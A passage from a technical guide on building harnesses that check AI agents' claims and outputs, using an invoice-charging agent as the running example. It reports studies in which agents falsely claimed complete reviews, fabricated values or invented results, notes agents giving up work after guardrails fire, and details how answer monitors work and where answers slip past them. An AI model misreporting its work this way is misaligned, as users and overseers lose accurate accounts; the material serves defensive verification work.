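As with a rejected tool call, the message should instead tell the model to go back to the invoice and copy both the line items and the total. The harness should also keep the rejected record and compare it with the new one. If a line item has changed but the model hasn't looked up the invoice again, the new value has no source. It is safest for the harness to calculate the total itself or copy it from the invoice database, without asking the model.

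### Required fields and the value "unknown"

A required field forces the model to enter a value. Suppose a payment request timed out and nobody knows whether the card was charged. If the schema allows only "charged" and "failed", the model can't give an accurate status. It may choose whichever status seems more likely and then fill in the other fields to match.

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, provide some evidence on what forced fields do. They had 22 models, all with publicly available weights, turn 995 email-style messages into records. Every prompt in this comparison included the schema, and in one condition the software also enforced it:

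| Outcome, summed over all models | Schema in prompt only | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |

Enforcement seems to have turned gaps into wrong values, but the increase could also come from the 1,579 outputs that no longer failed. These outputs now counted towards the other rows, and about four wrong values in each would account for the whole increase.

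Results are clearer for a single model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, which had almost no failed outputs in either condition. Under enforcement, its missing values nearly disappeared, but its entirely correct records fell from 433 to 364. The messages contained every value the schema required, so these models got values wrong that they could have found. A model may be even more likely to invent a value when the correct one isn't available.

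The remedy is to make "unknown" a valid answer:

```
status:          "charged", "failed" or "unknown"
charge_id:       text or null
unknown_reason:  "no_response", "not_found", "not_checked" or null
```

The harness can use the reason to choose its next step. After "no_response" it can query the payment service, and after "not_checked" it can send the agent back to check. Validation rules should require a reason with "unknown" and reject one with "charged".

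Ferguson and colleagues distinguish an explicit null from a missing field. They count a hallucination when the correct answer is null but the model writes a value, and an omission when a value exists but the model leaves out the field. A harness can make the same distinction by accepting null as an answer and treating a missing field as an error.

A field that can hold either text or null counts towards Anthropic's limit of 16 fields with more than one type. Adding "unknown" to a fixed list of values doesn't count, because the field still has only one type. To keep schemas simple, Anthropic suggests making optional fields required when they have a reasonable default. That would be a mistake for a charge, because a default of "0.00" would record an unknown amount as if the customer had paid nothing.

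OpenAI represents an optional field by allowing its value to be null. One of its examples allows a temperature unit to be text or null but lists only "F" and "C" as permitted values. A standard validator would reject null there, so a developer who validates the record again should add null to the list.

An "unknown" option helps only if the model detects that it lacks the information to answer. Like the instruction that Kaynar and colleagues tested, it probably does little when a tool returns partial data that looks complete. A model could also answer "unknown" instead of doing the work needed to find the answer, so the harness should track how often "unknown" appears and reject it when a receipt already provides the answer.

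### Rule engines and logic solvers

A few lines of ordinary code can apply the four invoice rules. A rule engine becomes useful when there are many rules or when people outside the software team maintain them, because it keeps the rules separate from the rest of the program. Using an engine doesn't improve the rules themselves, as Ravindran and Deochake's comparison of logic rules with ordinary code showed for tool calls.

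A logic solver can determine whether any set of values would satisfy all the rules at once, which simple rule checks can't do. This helps when a record contains unknown values. Suppose the agent reports lines of $40.00, $55.00 and "unknown", with a total of $90.00. Code that skips the sum rule when a line is missing would pass this record. A solver would reject it, because the third line would have to be –$5.00 and the rules don't allow negative lines. If the total were $120.00, the solver would find that the missing line must be $25.00. The harness should label that figure as a deduction, since it is only as reliable as the other three amounts.

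Solvers can also find conflicts between rules before any agent runs. Suppose one rule requires a charge number for every attempted payment, including failed ones, while another requires the charge number to be null when the status is "failed". No record of a failed attempt could then pass, and an agent that kept getting rejections might report "charged" or "unknown" to satisfy the checks. A developer can find the conflict by using the solver to search for a valid record of a failed attempt.

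A solver can check a prose answer only after a person or a model translates it into logical statements. Constrained decoding helps a model do this because a solver can't read a formula with a syntax error. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* includes reasoning problems in which a prover checks logical statements that the model writes. On these problems and the paper's other benchmarks, letting the model write an unconstrained draft first consistently increased the share of answers that were both valid and correct.

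However, the solver checks only the translation, which may not mean the same as the original text. Suppose a company's policy is "send a receipt only if the charge succeeded", and the model translates it as "if the charge succeeded, send a receipt". The solver would then accept a record with a receipt and no successful charge, which the policy forbids, and reject one with a successful charge and no receipt, which the policy allows. In a structured record, the facts are already in named fields, so only the rules need translating. A person can review the translated rules once before the harness applies them to every answer.

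## Checking the claims in an answer against the tool results

A structured record puts each fact in a named field, but most agents also write the user a message in prose. Suppose the invoice agent ends its run with "I charged $120.00 for invoice 4417, emailed the receipt, found no earlier payment in the past 90 days, and the customer should see it within two days." This message contains four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

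To check an answer, the harness splits it into claims and sorts them by kind. It then finds the relevant evidence for each claim, compares the two and gives a verdict. Suppose the harness recorded an invoice lookup, a search for payments since 4 November, a successful charge on 4 December and a successful email call.

| Claim after splitting | Kind | What the records must show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
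| On 4 December the agent charged the customer $120.00 for invoice 4417 | Action | A successful charge with this invoice, customer, amount and currency | Supported |
| After the charge, the agent emailed the customer a receipt for it | Action | A successful email call to the customer's stored address, with the receipt in it | Supported |
| Nobody paid towards invoice 4417 between 5 September and the charge | Absence | A complete search of that whole period with no payment in it | Undecidable, because the search began on 4 November |
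| The charge will appear on the customer's statement by 6 December | Prediction | Nothing in the trace can settle this | Not checkable yet |

Zhao's three verdicts are supported, undecidable and contradicted. The last would apply if the charge had been for $102.00. A prediction needs its own label because even a perfect record of the run can't confirm it, but the harness can still check what the prediction is based on. If the payment service's reply said "within two business days", the agent has changed the meaning by leaving out "business". Counting from Friday, 4 December 2026, two days end on Sunday, but two business days end on Tuesday.

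A claim that the agent took an action has to match a call that performs that action. Searching the trace for "120.00" isn't enough, because the invoice lookup also returned that figure, so the search would succeed even if the agent had never charged the card. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) avoids a similar mistake when testing whether an agent has read a file. It counts only lines that appear in no other file, since a shared line could have come from another file.

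### Splitting the message into claims

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research agents, includes the full instructions for this step. The model must limit each claim to one value, event, source or mechanism, keep every important qualifier, and give the position of the matching words in the answer. A harness can also use those positions to find parts of the answer that no claim covers. The instructions exclude forecasts, opinions and accounts of the agent's own process. A harness for the invoice agent would have to include the agent's accounts of what it did, because "I charged" and "I emailed" are the claims that matter most.

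Many current methods build on FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a reference source supports. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) shows that such splitting can lose details needed to check a claim. One example gives France's population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. Shortening this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the year and the exclusion, either of which could decide whether the figure is right.

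VeriScore, a method from 2024, keeps such details inside the claim. That preserves the meaning, but a single wrong year then makes the whole claim count as false. TriQua stores a core fact with separate qualifiers, so the checker can mark the part that is wrong. For the charge, a similar record might be:

```
core fact:    the agent charged customer C-2081
qualifiers:   amount  = 120.00 USD
              invoice = 4417
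              date    = 2026-12-04
```

If the agent had written $102.00, the harness could report that the amount was wrong and the rest was right.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method developed at Microsoft that extracts claims in three stages. A model first selects the sentences that contain something to verify and removes any parts that can't be verified. It then looks for ambiguity and tries to resolve it from the context. Finally, it splits each clarified sentence into claims, with any added context in brackets.

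If the context doesn't resolve an ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including its clear parts. This avoids checking something the writer didn't mean, but it would work poorly for the invoice message, where the "it" that the customer should see could be the charge or the email. A checker that followed this rule and couldn't tell which would discard the claim about the $120.00 charge because of a pronoun in the last clause. A harness should set aside only the unclear clause.

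Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with older methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for every method:

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

The claims VeriScore extracted were almost always faithful to the text, but they missed 44% of the verifiable details (see the second column), which would therefore reach the user unchecked. Newer models probably miss fewer, but a harness that reports "all claims supported" should also report how much of the message the claims covered.

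### Errors made in the splitting

A claim can lose the context that makes it true when it is split from the rest of an answer. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If a splitter writes only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker could find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and call the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson test for missing context by adding it back and checking whether the verdict changes. In the invoice message, "found no earlier payment" without "in the past 90 days" would fail this test, because a deposit from last year would contradict the short version but not the original.

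The opposite error is splitting claims too little. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that models tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. If "charged the card and emailed the receipt" is checked as a single claim, a checker may accept it when the tool results confirm only the charge.

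*VetScore* (2026) presents a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions and includes a hand check of 120 passages that had been split into claims. Eleven of the splits had problems: five slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a pronoun unresolved and one gave an uninformative claim. Correcting them changed the affected scores by only 0.07 on average. An average change this small is reassuring for a score over a long answer, but less so for a payment report, where a slight change of meaning can turn "authorised" into "paid".

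Splitting a claim into pieces doesn't always improve the verdict. When Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on short claims that came with their evidence, checking each claim whole gave a higher F1, a score that combines missed errors and false alarms. The whole-claim check scored 86.2% against TriQua's 85.9% with one model, and 87.6% against 83.5% with a smaller one. TriQua was stricter because it rejected the whole claim if any piece was rejected. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when each piece has its own evidence and gets a reliable verdict, but can otherwise have no effect or make the results worse.

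An agent's report on its actions is easy to check when split into separate claims, since each action should have its own record. For longer factual statements, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) suggests a safeguard. Its system finds evidence for the pieces, then scores that evidence again against the full claim to restore the context lost in splitting.

### When "none found" means "none"

The invoice agent's statement that it "found no earlier payment" is literally true, because its search returned none. But the user will take this to mean that there was no payment in 90 days, and the search covered only 30.

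Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a precise rule for such cases. Suppose the evidence contains no match. The answer "no" is justified only under two conditions:

```
1. the evidence is complete for the scope it describes
2. that scope contains the whole scope of the question

otherwise the answer is "unknown"
```

One of their examples is the question of whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the main track doesn't settle this, because the paper could be in another track. The payment search has the same problem. It may be complete since 4 November, but it doesn't cover 5 September to 3 November.

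For the claim about earlier payments, the harness can test the conditions in code. It reads the dates from the arguments the search ran with, including any default period the service applied, and confirms that they reach back to 5 September. It also has to confirm that the search succeeded and returned its last page. The search must also cover every type of payment the claim covers, because a search of card payments could span all 90 days and still miss a bank transfer. If the search was too narrow, the harness can run a wider one, which would replace "undecidable" with a definite verdict.

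Language models are unreliable at this comparison. Min and colleagues built pairs of questions that had the same facts and differed only in the coverage of the evidence. Models from three families often recognised complete evidence, but they also treated partial evidence as complete when the text only implied that it was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unnecessary "unknown" answers. When the models had to describe the scope of the question and of the evidence separately, they most often made their first mistake in describing the evidence. A receipt gives the harness the scope of the evidence directly, as dates and filters.

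### Claims to have checked everything

"I reviewed all the files" is a similar claim, and Smyth and colleagues measured how often it is false. They asked twelve models to review documents and code that fit comfortably in each model's context, with no broken tools and no pressure to lie. A program counted a file as touched if even one of its unique lines had reached the agent or a subagent. A separate model then read the final reply and the coverage measurement, and classified what the agent had said about its coverage.

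In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

A check of explicit claims would have caught only the first group. Two models show how misleading that could be:

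| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

An agent can pass a claim check by claiming less. Grok-4.6 looks far more honest than Claude Opus 5 when judged by false claims alone, but it disclosed the gap in only 24% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 5.

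The harness therefore also needs to start from the task and the trace and check that the answer covers them. It can list the user's requests and confirm that the answer addresses each one. It can also list every successful write and look for it in the answer. Pysklo and colleagues treat unexplained changes as failures, and a harness could likewise flag a refund that appears in the trace but not in the agent's message.

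### Rounding, units, totals and paraphrase

Exact text matching rejects many correct claims, because an answer can express the same value differently from the tool.

| Answer | Tool result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "$120.00" | 12000, in cents | Convert both to whole cents |
| "about $49,000 in revenue" | 48,750 | Round the result to the precision of the answer |
| "the first two lines come to $95.00" | 40.00 and 55.00 | Add the two lines |
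| "the invoice is settled" | A charge of $60.00 succeeded | Look up the outstanding balance |

How closely an amount must match the tool result should depend on the claim. Rounding $48,750 to $49,000 is fine in a summary, but a checker that allows rounding everywhere could also accept "about $100" for a charge of $120.00. Amounts that somebody paid or owes should match to the cent. When a claim involves a currency conversion, the exchange rate and its date also need a source.

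A derived figure may not appear in any tool result. Zhou and colleagues count it as supported only if the numbers behind it are in the trace. One of their cases shows how recalculation can expose an error. An agent wrote that shares in the toy company Pop Mart were up 16.6% since the start of the year. But it had retrieved a bank report that put them down 18% at HK$153.7, and a later closing price of HK$155.1. From these figures:

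```
price at start of year  =  153.7 / (1 - 0.18)   =  187.4
change since then       =  155.1 / 187.4 - 1    =  about -17%
```

The trace contained all the numbers needed for the correct answer, so a check that looked only for retrieved evidence would have found that evidence. The program also has to choose the right calculation, because a sum over the wrong rows or a percentage of the wrong base produces a precise figure that is irrelevant to the claim.

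Paraphrased claims are easiest to check when they describe actions. The harness can use a short list to link "charged", "billed" and "took payment" to the charge tool, then compare the claim with the call's arguments. "Settled" doesn't belong on that list, because a charge can cover only part of an invoice, such as $60.00 of $120.00. For claims about a document's content, the harness usually needs a model, but it can ask the model about one claim and one passage at a time. The model should quote the words it relies on, so that the harness can confirm with an exact search that they appear in the tool result.

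### The monitor of Kaynar and colleagues

In their experiment with broken tools, Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that reviews the agent's final answer. An early version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. The model had no way to verify the answers, so it was judging how plausible they looked.

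The later version uses code for everything except one narrow question:

| Stage | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grounding | Code extracts the answer's main values and vetoes it if none of them appears in any tool output | "Revenue was $70,000", when no tool returned that figure |
| 2. Restatement | If the answer contains no checkable value, code asks the agent to state its result and checks again | "I have calculated the revenue" |
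| 3. Recomputation | For a sum, average or count, code recalculates the value from the retrieved rows and vetoes a mismatch | "$102.00" for lines of $40.00, $55.00 and $25.00 |
| 4. Drift | A model vetoes the answer if it addresses a materially different question | The customer's total debt instead of the total of one invoice |

Recomputation runs before the grounding stage can veto anything, because a plain search of the tool outputs can reject a correct total. If a lookup returned only the three lines, the correct total of $120.00 would not appear in any tool output. But when the task asked for a value derived from a total, such as a converted total, recomputation sometimes checked the wrong figure and vetoed a correct answer.

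The prompt for the drift check says that code has already verified the numbers and that the model must not judge fabrication or arithmetic. The model also must not veto an honest report that data was unavailable. After any veto, the agent gets a specific instruction and may revise its answer once, so it can still give a correct answer if the veto was mistaken.

Across all faulted runs, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Fabrication fell for all four agents. The share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for the smaller Llama model, from 33% to 55% for the larger one, and from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4, but it fell by 5.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the monitor ran without the drift check, 54.7% of answers were correct and 13.4% were fabricated.

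These gains come from more than checking the final answer. Once a tool had failed, the monitor's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also reviewed each later step and could send the agent up to five instructions per run, for example to stop repeating a hopeless call or to try another source. It averaged 6.4 calls per run. The model was stronger than any of the agents, and its advice may explain much of the rise in correct answers, since rejecting a wrong answer doesn't by itself find the right data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this advice from that of checking the answer. Kaynar and colleagues attribute the gap between the full monitor and their "code-only" version to the drift check, which suggests that the step-by-step supervision ran in both.

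### Where the monitor fails

Fabrication was most common on truncated data, where the full monitor lowered the rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data, the monitor never acted because no error had triggered it. Running it every time wouldn't help much, since recomputing a total can't reveal missing rows. Detecting those requires checking that the tool result is complete.

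A different weakness of the grounding rule is that it rejects an answer only if *none* of the main values appears in a tool output, so an answer with one true number can pass even if another is false. Suppose the agent writes "Invoice 4417 totals $120.00, and the customer has $45.00 of credit left", but it invented the credit. The lookup returned $120.00, so the answer passes the first stage. It also passes the drift check if the user asked about both figures, because the model is instructed not to judge fabrication. "I charged $120.00" would also pass if the agent had looked up the invoice but never made the charge. Kaynar and colleagues mostly tested agents on requests for data, where wholly invented answers are a common failure, but an agent that moves money needs a check on each claim.

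An alternative is to require every value in the answer to appear in the tool outputs. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested such a rule on 1,917 runs in which agents had to say where a function or class was defined in a Python project. Code extracted every identifier, file path and number from the answer and searched for it in the tool outputs. Of all the answers, 20.9% passed this check, while a judge model that read the whole trace accepted only 6.4%.

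The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of answers, but mostly because both rejected so many. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treated the rule as necessary but not sufficient, but their figures don't fit that well. Given those three percentages, both can have accepted only about 2.5% of answers, so the rule rejected about three-fifths of the answers the judge accepted. Passing the rule was clearly neither necessary nor sufficient for the judge's approval, though the experiment can't show which was right without human labels.

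Refusals also pass a rule about every value in an answer, because they contain no values to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told agents to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but for the larger models most of the additional passes were refusals. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor partly addresses this problem with a restatement stage that calls for a result. A harness could also count refusals separately, so that an agent doesn't appear more reliable just because it answers less often.

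Checking each claim separately avoids both extremes. The harness compares $120.00 with the amount field of the charge and $45.00 with the customer's credit balance, and records a result for each. This takes more work than searching for numbers, because a developer has to specify which tool and field can support each kind of claim.

### Unsupported and false claims

Zhou and colleagues examined what it implies when a harness finds no support for a claim in the trace. They used 4,140 answers to 230 financial questions, written by 18 combinations of model and harness. Their auditor, a language model with tools, first looked for support in the trace, excluding the agent's own reasoning and restatements. It then judged whether the claim was true, using outside sources where the trace was insufficient or contradictory. It could call a claim refuted only if it found specific conflicting evidence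 about the same subject and period.

| Outcome | Support in the trace | Outside evidence | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any result | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 |
| True but ungrounded | No | Confirms it | The cost of capital includes lenders' interest and investors' required return |
| Unverified | No | Doesn't settle it | Core properties yield 5 to 5.5% |
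| Hallucinated | No | Contradicts it | Pop Mart shares were up 16.6% |

If every unsupported claim had been counted as a hallucination, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, depending on the agent. The rate was highest for GPT-6 Astra, which stated many things correctly without looking them up. About 16.2% of its claims had no support in the trace, but 14.8% of all its claims were unsupported and true, and only 0.03% were unsupported and false.

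DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run in a harness called Pi, had the lowest rate, with 3.5% of its claims lacking support. The auditor found fewer than one in five of those unsupported claims to be false. Most of the others were true or impossible to settle.

A low hallucination rate per claim can still affect many users. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Pi, 0.62% of claims were hallucinated, but each answer contained about 127 claims, and 41.7% of answers had at least one hallucination. If errors were spread evenly and independently, about 55% of answers would have one (1 – (1 – 0.0062)^127). The actual share is lower partly because errors cluster in certain answers. This clustering helps a company that wants to send the worst answers to a person for review.

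Human experts agreed with 92.3% of the audit's sampled verdicts on whether claims were supported and 91.6% of those on whether claims were true, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. GPT-6 Astra's rate corresponds to only two false claims out of 7,380, so a few wrong verdicts could change it severalfold. The audit had only a partial trace for Seed-2.1-pro, and less than 1% of that agent's claims counted as grounded, which probably reflects the missing records more than the agent's work.

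Support in the trace didn't guarantee that a claim was true either. The agent took the inflation figure from retrieved notes on a book, but the notes were wrong. The book gives about 2.5% for that period and uses 3% as an assumption about the future. Zhou and colleagues classify the claim as grounded because the error began in the source. That is fair to the agent, but a user who relies on the figure is still misled, so the researchers' quality score can include a deduction for such errors.

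The false-alarm rates don't carry over to an agent's claims about its own actions, which the AgenticFinBench instructions exclude. A model can't have learned from training that it emailed a receipt this morning, as it could have learned what the cost of capital is. If the harness logs every route the agent could use to send email, and the log contains no call that sent the receipt, the claim "I emailed the receipt" is false. If the agent could also have sent the email from an unmonitored command line, or part of the log is missing, the claim is undecidable.

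The harness should therefore choose its next step by the kind of unsupported claim. If the agent states a fact about the world, the harness can look for an outside source or mark the statement as unchecked. If the agent says that something is absent, the harness can run the wider search. If the agent says that an action was taken, the harness can query the service that would hold the record, and it should withhold the claim from the user until it has the result.

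## Acting on a failed check and measuring whether checks help

Suppose an agent says "I emailed the receipt", but the claim check finds no successful email call. The harness's next step should depend on whether anyone can still fix the problem and how much harm a mistake would cause. Any response will also affect some runs in which nothing was wrong, so developers have to measure whether a check helps.

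### Five responses to a failed check

| Response | Where it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | An irreversible action that hasn't run yet, such as a charge of $1,200.00 | Legitimate work may not get done |
| Return a correction and allow one revision | A mistake the agent can fix from evidence within reach, such as a wrong total in its report | More model calls and a delay |
| Withhold the answer | An answer that someone would act on without checking | Users lose some correct answers |
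| Pass the case to a person | An irreversible action with an unclear outcome, such as a charge that timed out | Staff time and a longer delay |
| Deliver the answer with a warning | A statement the reader can check, or a decision that is easy to reverse | Readers may learn to ignore warnings |

Withholding an agent's answer doesn't undo its actions. If the customer has already paid, blocking the agent's message only leaves the customer uninformed. The harness can instead write its own message from the receipts, saying, for example, that the $120.00 charge went through but that it couldn't confirm the email.

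Telling the agent about a problem doesn't reliably stop it either. *AgentAbstain* (2026) analysed 1,637 runs in which the agent should have stopped because of a problem it encountered during the run, such as a broken tool or conflicting evidence. In 27.6% of them, the reason to stop appeared in a tool result and the agent went ahead anyway. The executor therefore has to enforce the stop when an action is irreversible.

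Refusals can make an agent drop work it could still have done. Reviewers of *AgentGuard* (2026), a set of 15 guardrails for a coding agent, found that it made 129 runs safer, but 55 runs lost some harmless work. The main remaining problem was agents giving up too early after a guardrail fired. A refusal message could help by listing the steps still allowed, such as continuing with the next invoice.

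Letting the agent correct its calls avoids some of that loss. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked each proposed tool call for bad arguments, skipped tools and needless calls. The agent received the objections and could revise its plan up to twice. After that, the harness blocked the call and sent a person an alert with the full history. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, this fixed 30 of the 151 runs that had previously failed and broke 2 of the 429 that had succeeded.

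Those figures probably overstate how well the method works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered the guardrails, helped write the test scenarios and graded the results, so the guardrails and the grader may miss the same errors. The two broken runs also don't show how often the guardrails flagged a correct call, because an agent can still finish the task after a false alarm.

The harness could also have another model rewrite the faulty output. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), rewriting on the server reduced the content's usefulness by 22.3%. Letting the agent repair its own output, or blocking it and asking for another attempt, preserved more usefulness but gave less consistent safety. A rewritten payment report would also need checking, because it is new model text.

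### Matching the response to the possible harm

Two calls can be equally likely to be wrong and still deserve different treatment. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, choose the response with the lowest expected cost:

```
cost = g × p × c  +  0.02 × k  +  0.015 × q

p = probability that the call is wrong
c = harm if it is wrong, from 0 to 1
g = share of wrong calls that still get through
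k = computing cost of the response
q = demand on people's time
```

They assume that g is 1 for running the call directly, 0.42 for checking it first, 0.15 for trying it in a sandbox and 0.04 for asking a person. The table applies the formula to three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with invented values for the harm:

| Call | Harm | Run it | Check first | Sandbox | Ask a person |
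|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the invoice | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | – | – |
| Edit a note on it | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.05 | **0.04** | – |
| Charge the customer | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | **0.06** |

In a simulation with runs of 20 actions, this rule let at least one seriously harmful action through in 7.02% of runs. A rule that used only the probability of error, with the same amount of computing, let one through in 14.75%. Ranking calls by probability times harm did slightly better (5.82%), but it sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for the first rule. When the first rule could only check calls, without sandboxes or approvals, the rate was 15.53%.

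These results can only rank the rules under the simulation's assumptions about how well each response works. If a manager approved everything without reading it, g would rise from 0.04 to 1, and the approvals would add work without preventing any harm. Reviewing even 8.7% of actions would require about 17,400 approvals a day at a company with 10,000 daily runs of 20 actions each.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

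Suppose an agent writes 1,000 answers and 5% are wrong. A check detects 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 4% of the correct ones, rates close to those Basu reported for tool receipts.

```
true flags   =  1,000 ×  5% × 90%  =  45
false flags  =  1,000 × 95% ×  4%  =  38
```

Only 45 of the 83 flags (54%) are right, and the check misses five wrong answers. If the harness withholds every flagged answer, users lose 38 correct answers. If it sends flagged answers back to the agent for revision, most of those 38 should survive, but the revisions require some extra model calls.

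If it passes the 83 flagged answers to people, someone has to read them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), judging one agent run took about 10.8 minutes of reviewers' time. At that rate, reviewing the 83 answers would take about 15 hours, compared with 180 hours for all 1,000.

The proportion of correct flags falls quickly as the agent improves, even if the check stays the same:

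| Answers that are wrong | True flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 32 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 38 | 54% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 39.8 | 10% |
| 0.18% | 1.6 | 39.9 | 4% |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's classifier flagged false reports by Mythos 5.1 in training. At that rate, a reviewer would read about 25 correct answers for every wrong one. If 0.5% of answers are wrong, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.45% for half the flags to be right. An exact comparison of the charged amount with the invoice might achieve that, but a model's judgement of a whole message probably won't.

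### Fewer wrong answers can mean fewer answers

Withholding answers reduces the number of wrong ones that users receive, even if the harness chooses which answers to withhold at random. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline a case to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for balancing errors against the penalty for declining.

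The check in the example above easily passes this test. Withholding 83 of the 1,000 answers at random would leave about 46 wrong answers, while the check leaves five.

Gurram ran the same comparison on a rule-based monitor that withholds suspicious answers. One layer withholds the answer after the second tool or validation error. Another withholds any answer containing a number that appears in no tool result. A third only logs expressions of uncertainty. The monitor makes no model calls and takes about seven microseconds per run.

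On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, which looks like a large improvement. But it withheld the answer on 33.5% of tasks. Withholding the same number at random would have given:

```
55.8% × (1 – 0.335) = 37.1%
```

So only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right answers to withhold, and that benefit came from the error layer. The error layer acted 139 times, and 85% of the answers it withheld were on tasks the agent had got wrong without the monitor. The number-matching layer acted 62 times and was right 24% of the time, compared with about 56% for picking answers at random. This was partly because its pattern treated list numbering and parts of dates as data. For example, an answer that began "1. Charged $120.00" could fail because no tool had returned the number 1.

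With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the monitor reduced the share of questions answered wrongly from 55.3% to 31.3%, but withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced it to 24.7%. Only 29.9% of the answers the monitor let through were correct, compared with 44.7% without it.

These scores came from a crude text match. When Gurram re-scored the GPT-4o-mini runs with a stricter program, the monitor did worse than chance at picking out wrong answers. It withheld answers on 186 of the 475 tasks that the program could grade. Without the monitor, the agent had been wrong on 100 of those 186 tasks. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones.

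Gurram attributes part of this to differences between runs, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagree on about 15% of grades. But random differences should pull the result towards 130, not below it. A more likely explanation is that the error layer can act only when the agent attempts a tool call. Agents that never call a tool and invent the result are always wrong on these tasks, but the monitor has no tool results to compare their answers with.

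The harness also caused many of the errors that the monitor caught, because it didn't show the model which parameters each tool accepts. Once it did, the error layer acted on only 2.7% of runs, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without a monitor rose from 28.2% to 54.5%, a much larger improvement than the monitor had produced.

### Why allowing a revision worked better

Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that sends a suspicious answer back for one revision. The fabricated share of the agents' definite answers, right or wrong, fell from 27.5% without the monitor to 16.1% with it. Withholding more answers can't explain the drop, because the share of runs with a definite answer rose from 62.9% to 67.1%. Random withholding would have reduced the number of answers and left the fabricated share about the same.

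Letting the agent revise its answer also limits the damage from mistaken objections. If rejections by the early, model-only version of this monitor had been final, users would have lost every correct answer it rejected.

The two studies still don't prove that revision is better than withholding, because they differ in other ways. Kaynar and colleagues broke a tool in almost every run and had a stronger model advise their agents during the run. Gurram's monitor worked on ordinary tasks and used no model. The studies also used different agents, tasks and grading methods.

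A fair test would use the same check on the same tasks and change only what the harness does when the check fails. It would also need a condition in which the harness sends back randomly chosen answers with an equally detailed request to look again, because some answers may improve just from a second attempt. Kaynar and colleagues didn't measure how many do.

### Finding out what really happened

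All these measurements require a reliable way to tell which runs went wrong. Developers can use replay, state comparison or a ledger of effects.

Replay means running a logged call again and comparing the results. Gurram's weather, medical and shopping tools always return the same result for the same arguments. When Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls, every result matched, apart from the dates on which the forecasts ran. Replay wouldn't work for a live charge, because it would bill the customer again, or for data that changes between calls.

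State comparison, which Pysklo and colleagues use, shows what changed between the start and end of a run. A ledger of effects, as in Li's LIMBO benchmark, also records intermediate events, such as a double charge that was later refunded.

State comparison can give the wrong verdict when the expected state is wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks, and they disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of them. In one τ²-Bench task, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a person without processing either return, but it passed because the benchmark expected an unchanged database. In another task, the agent correctly answered that the user's remaining flights cost $708, but it failed because the benchmark expected $1,628, which included flights the user was cancelling.

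Gurram's stricter program, called a validator, combines checks of the actions with a check of the answer. It works out the required calls from the user's request, and a run has to pass all four parts:

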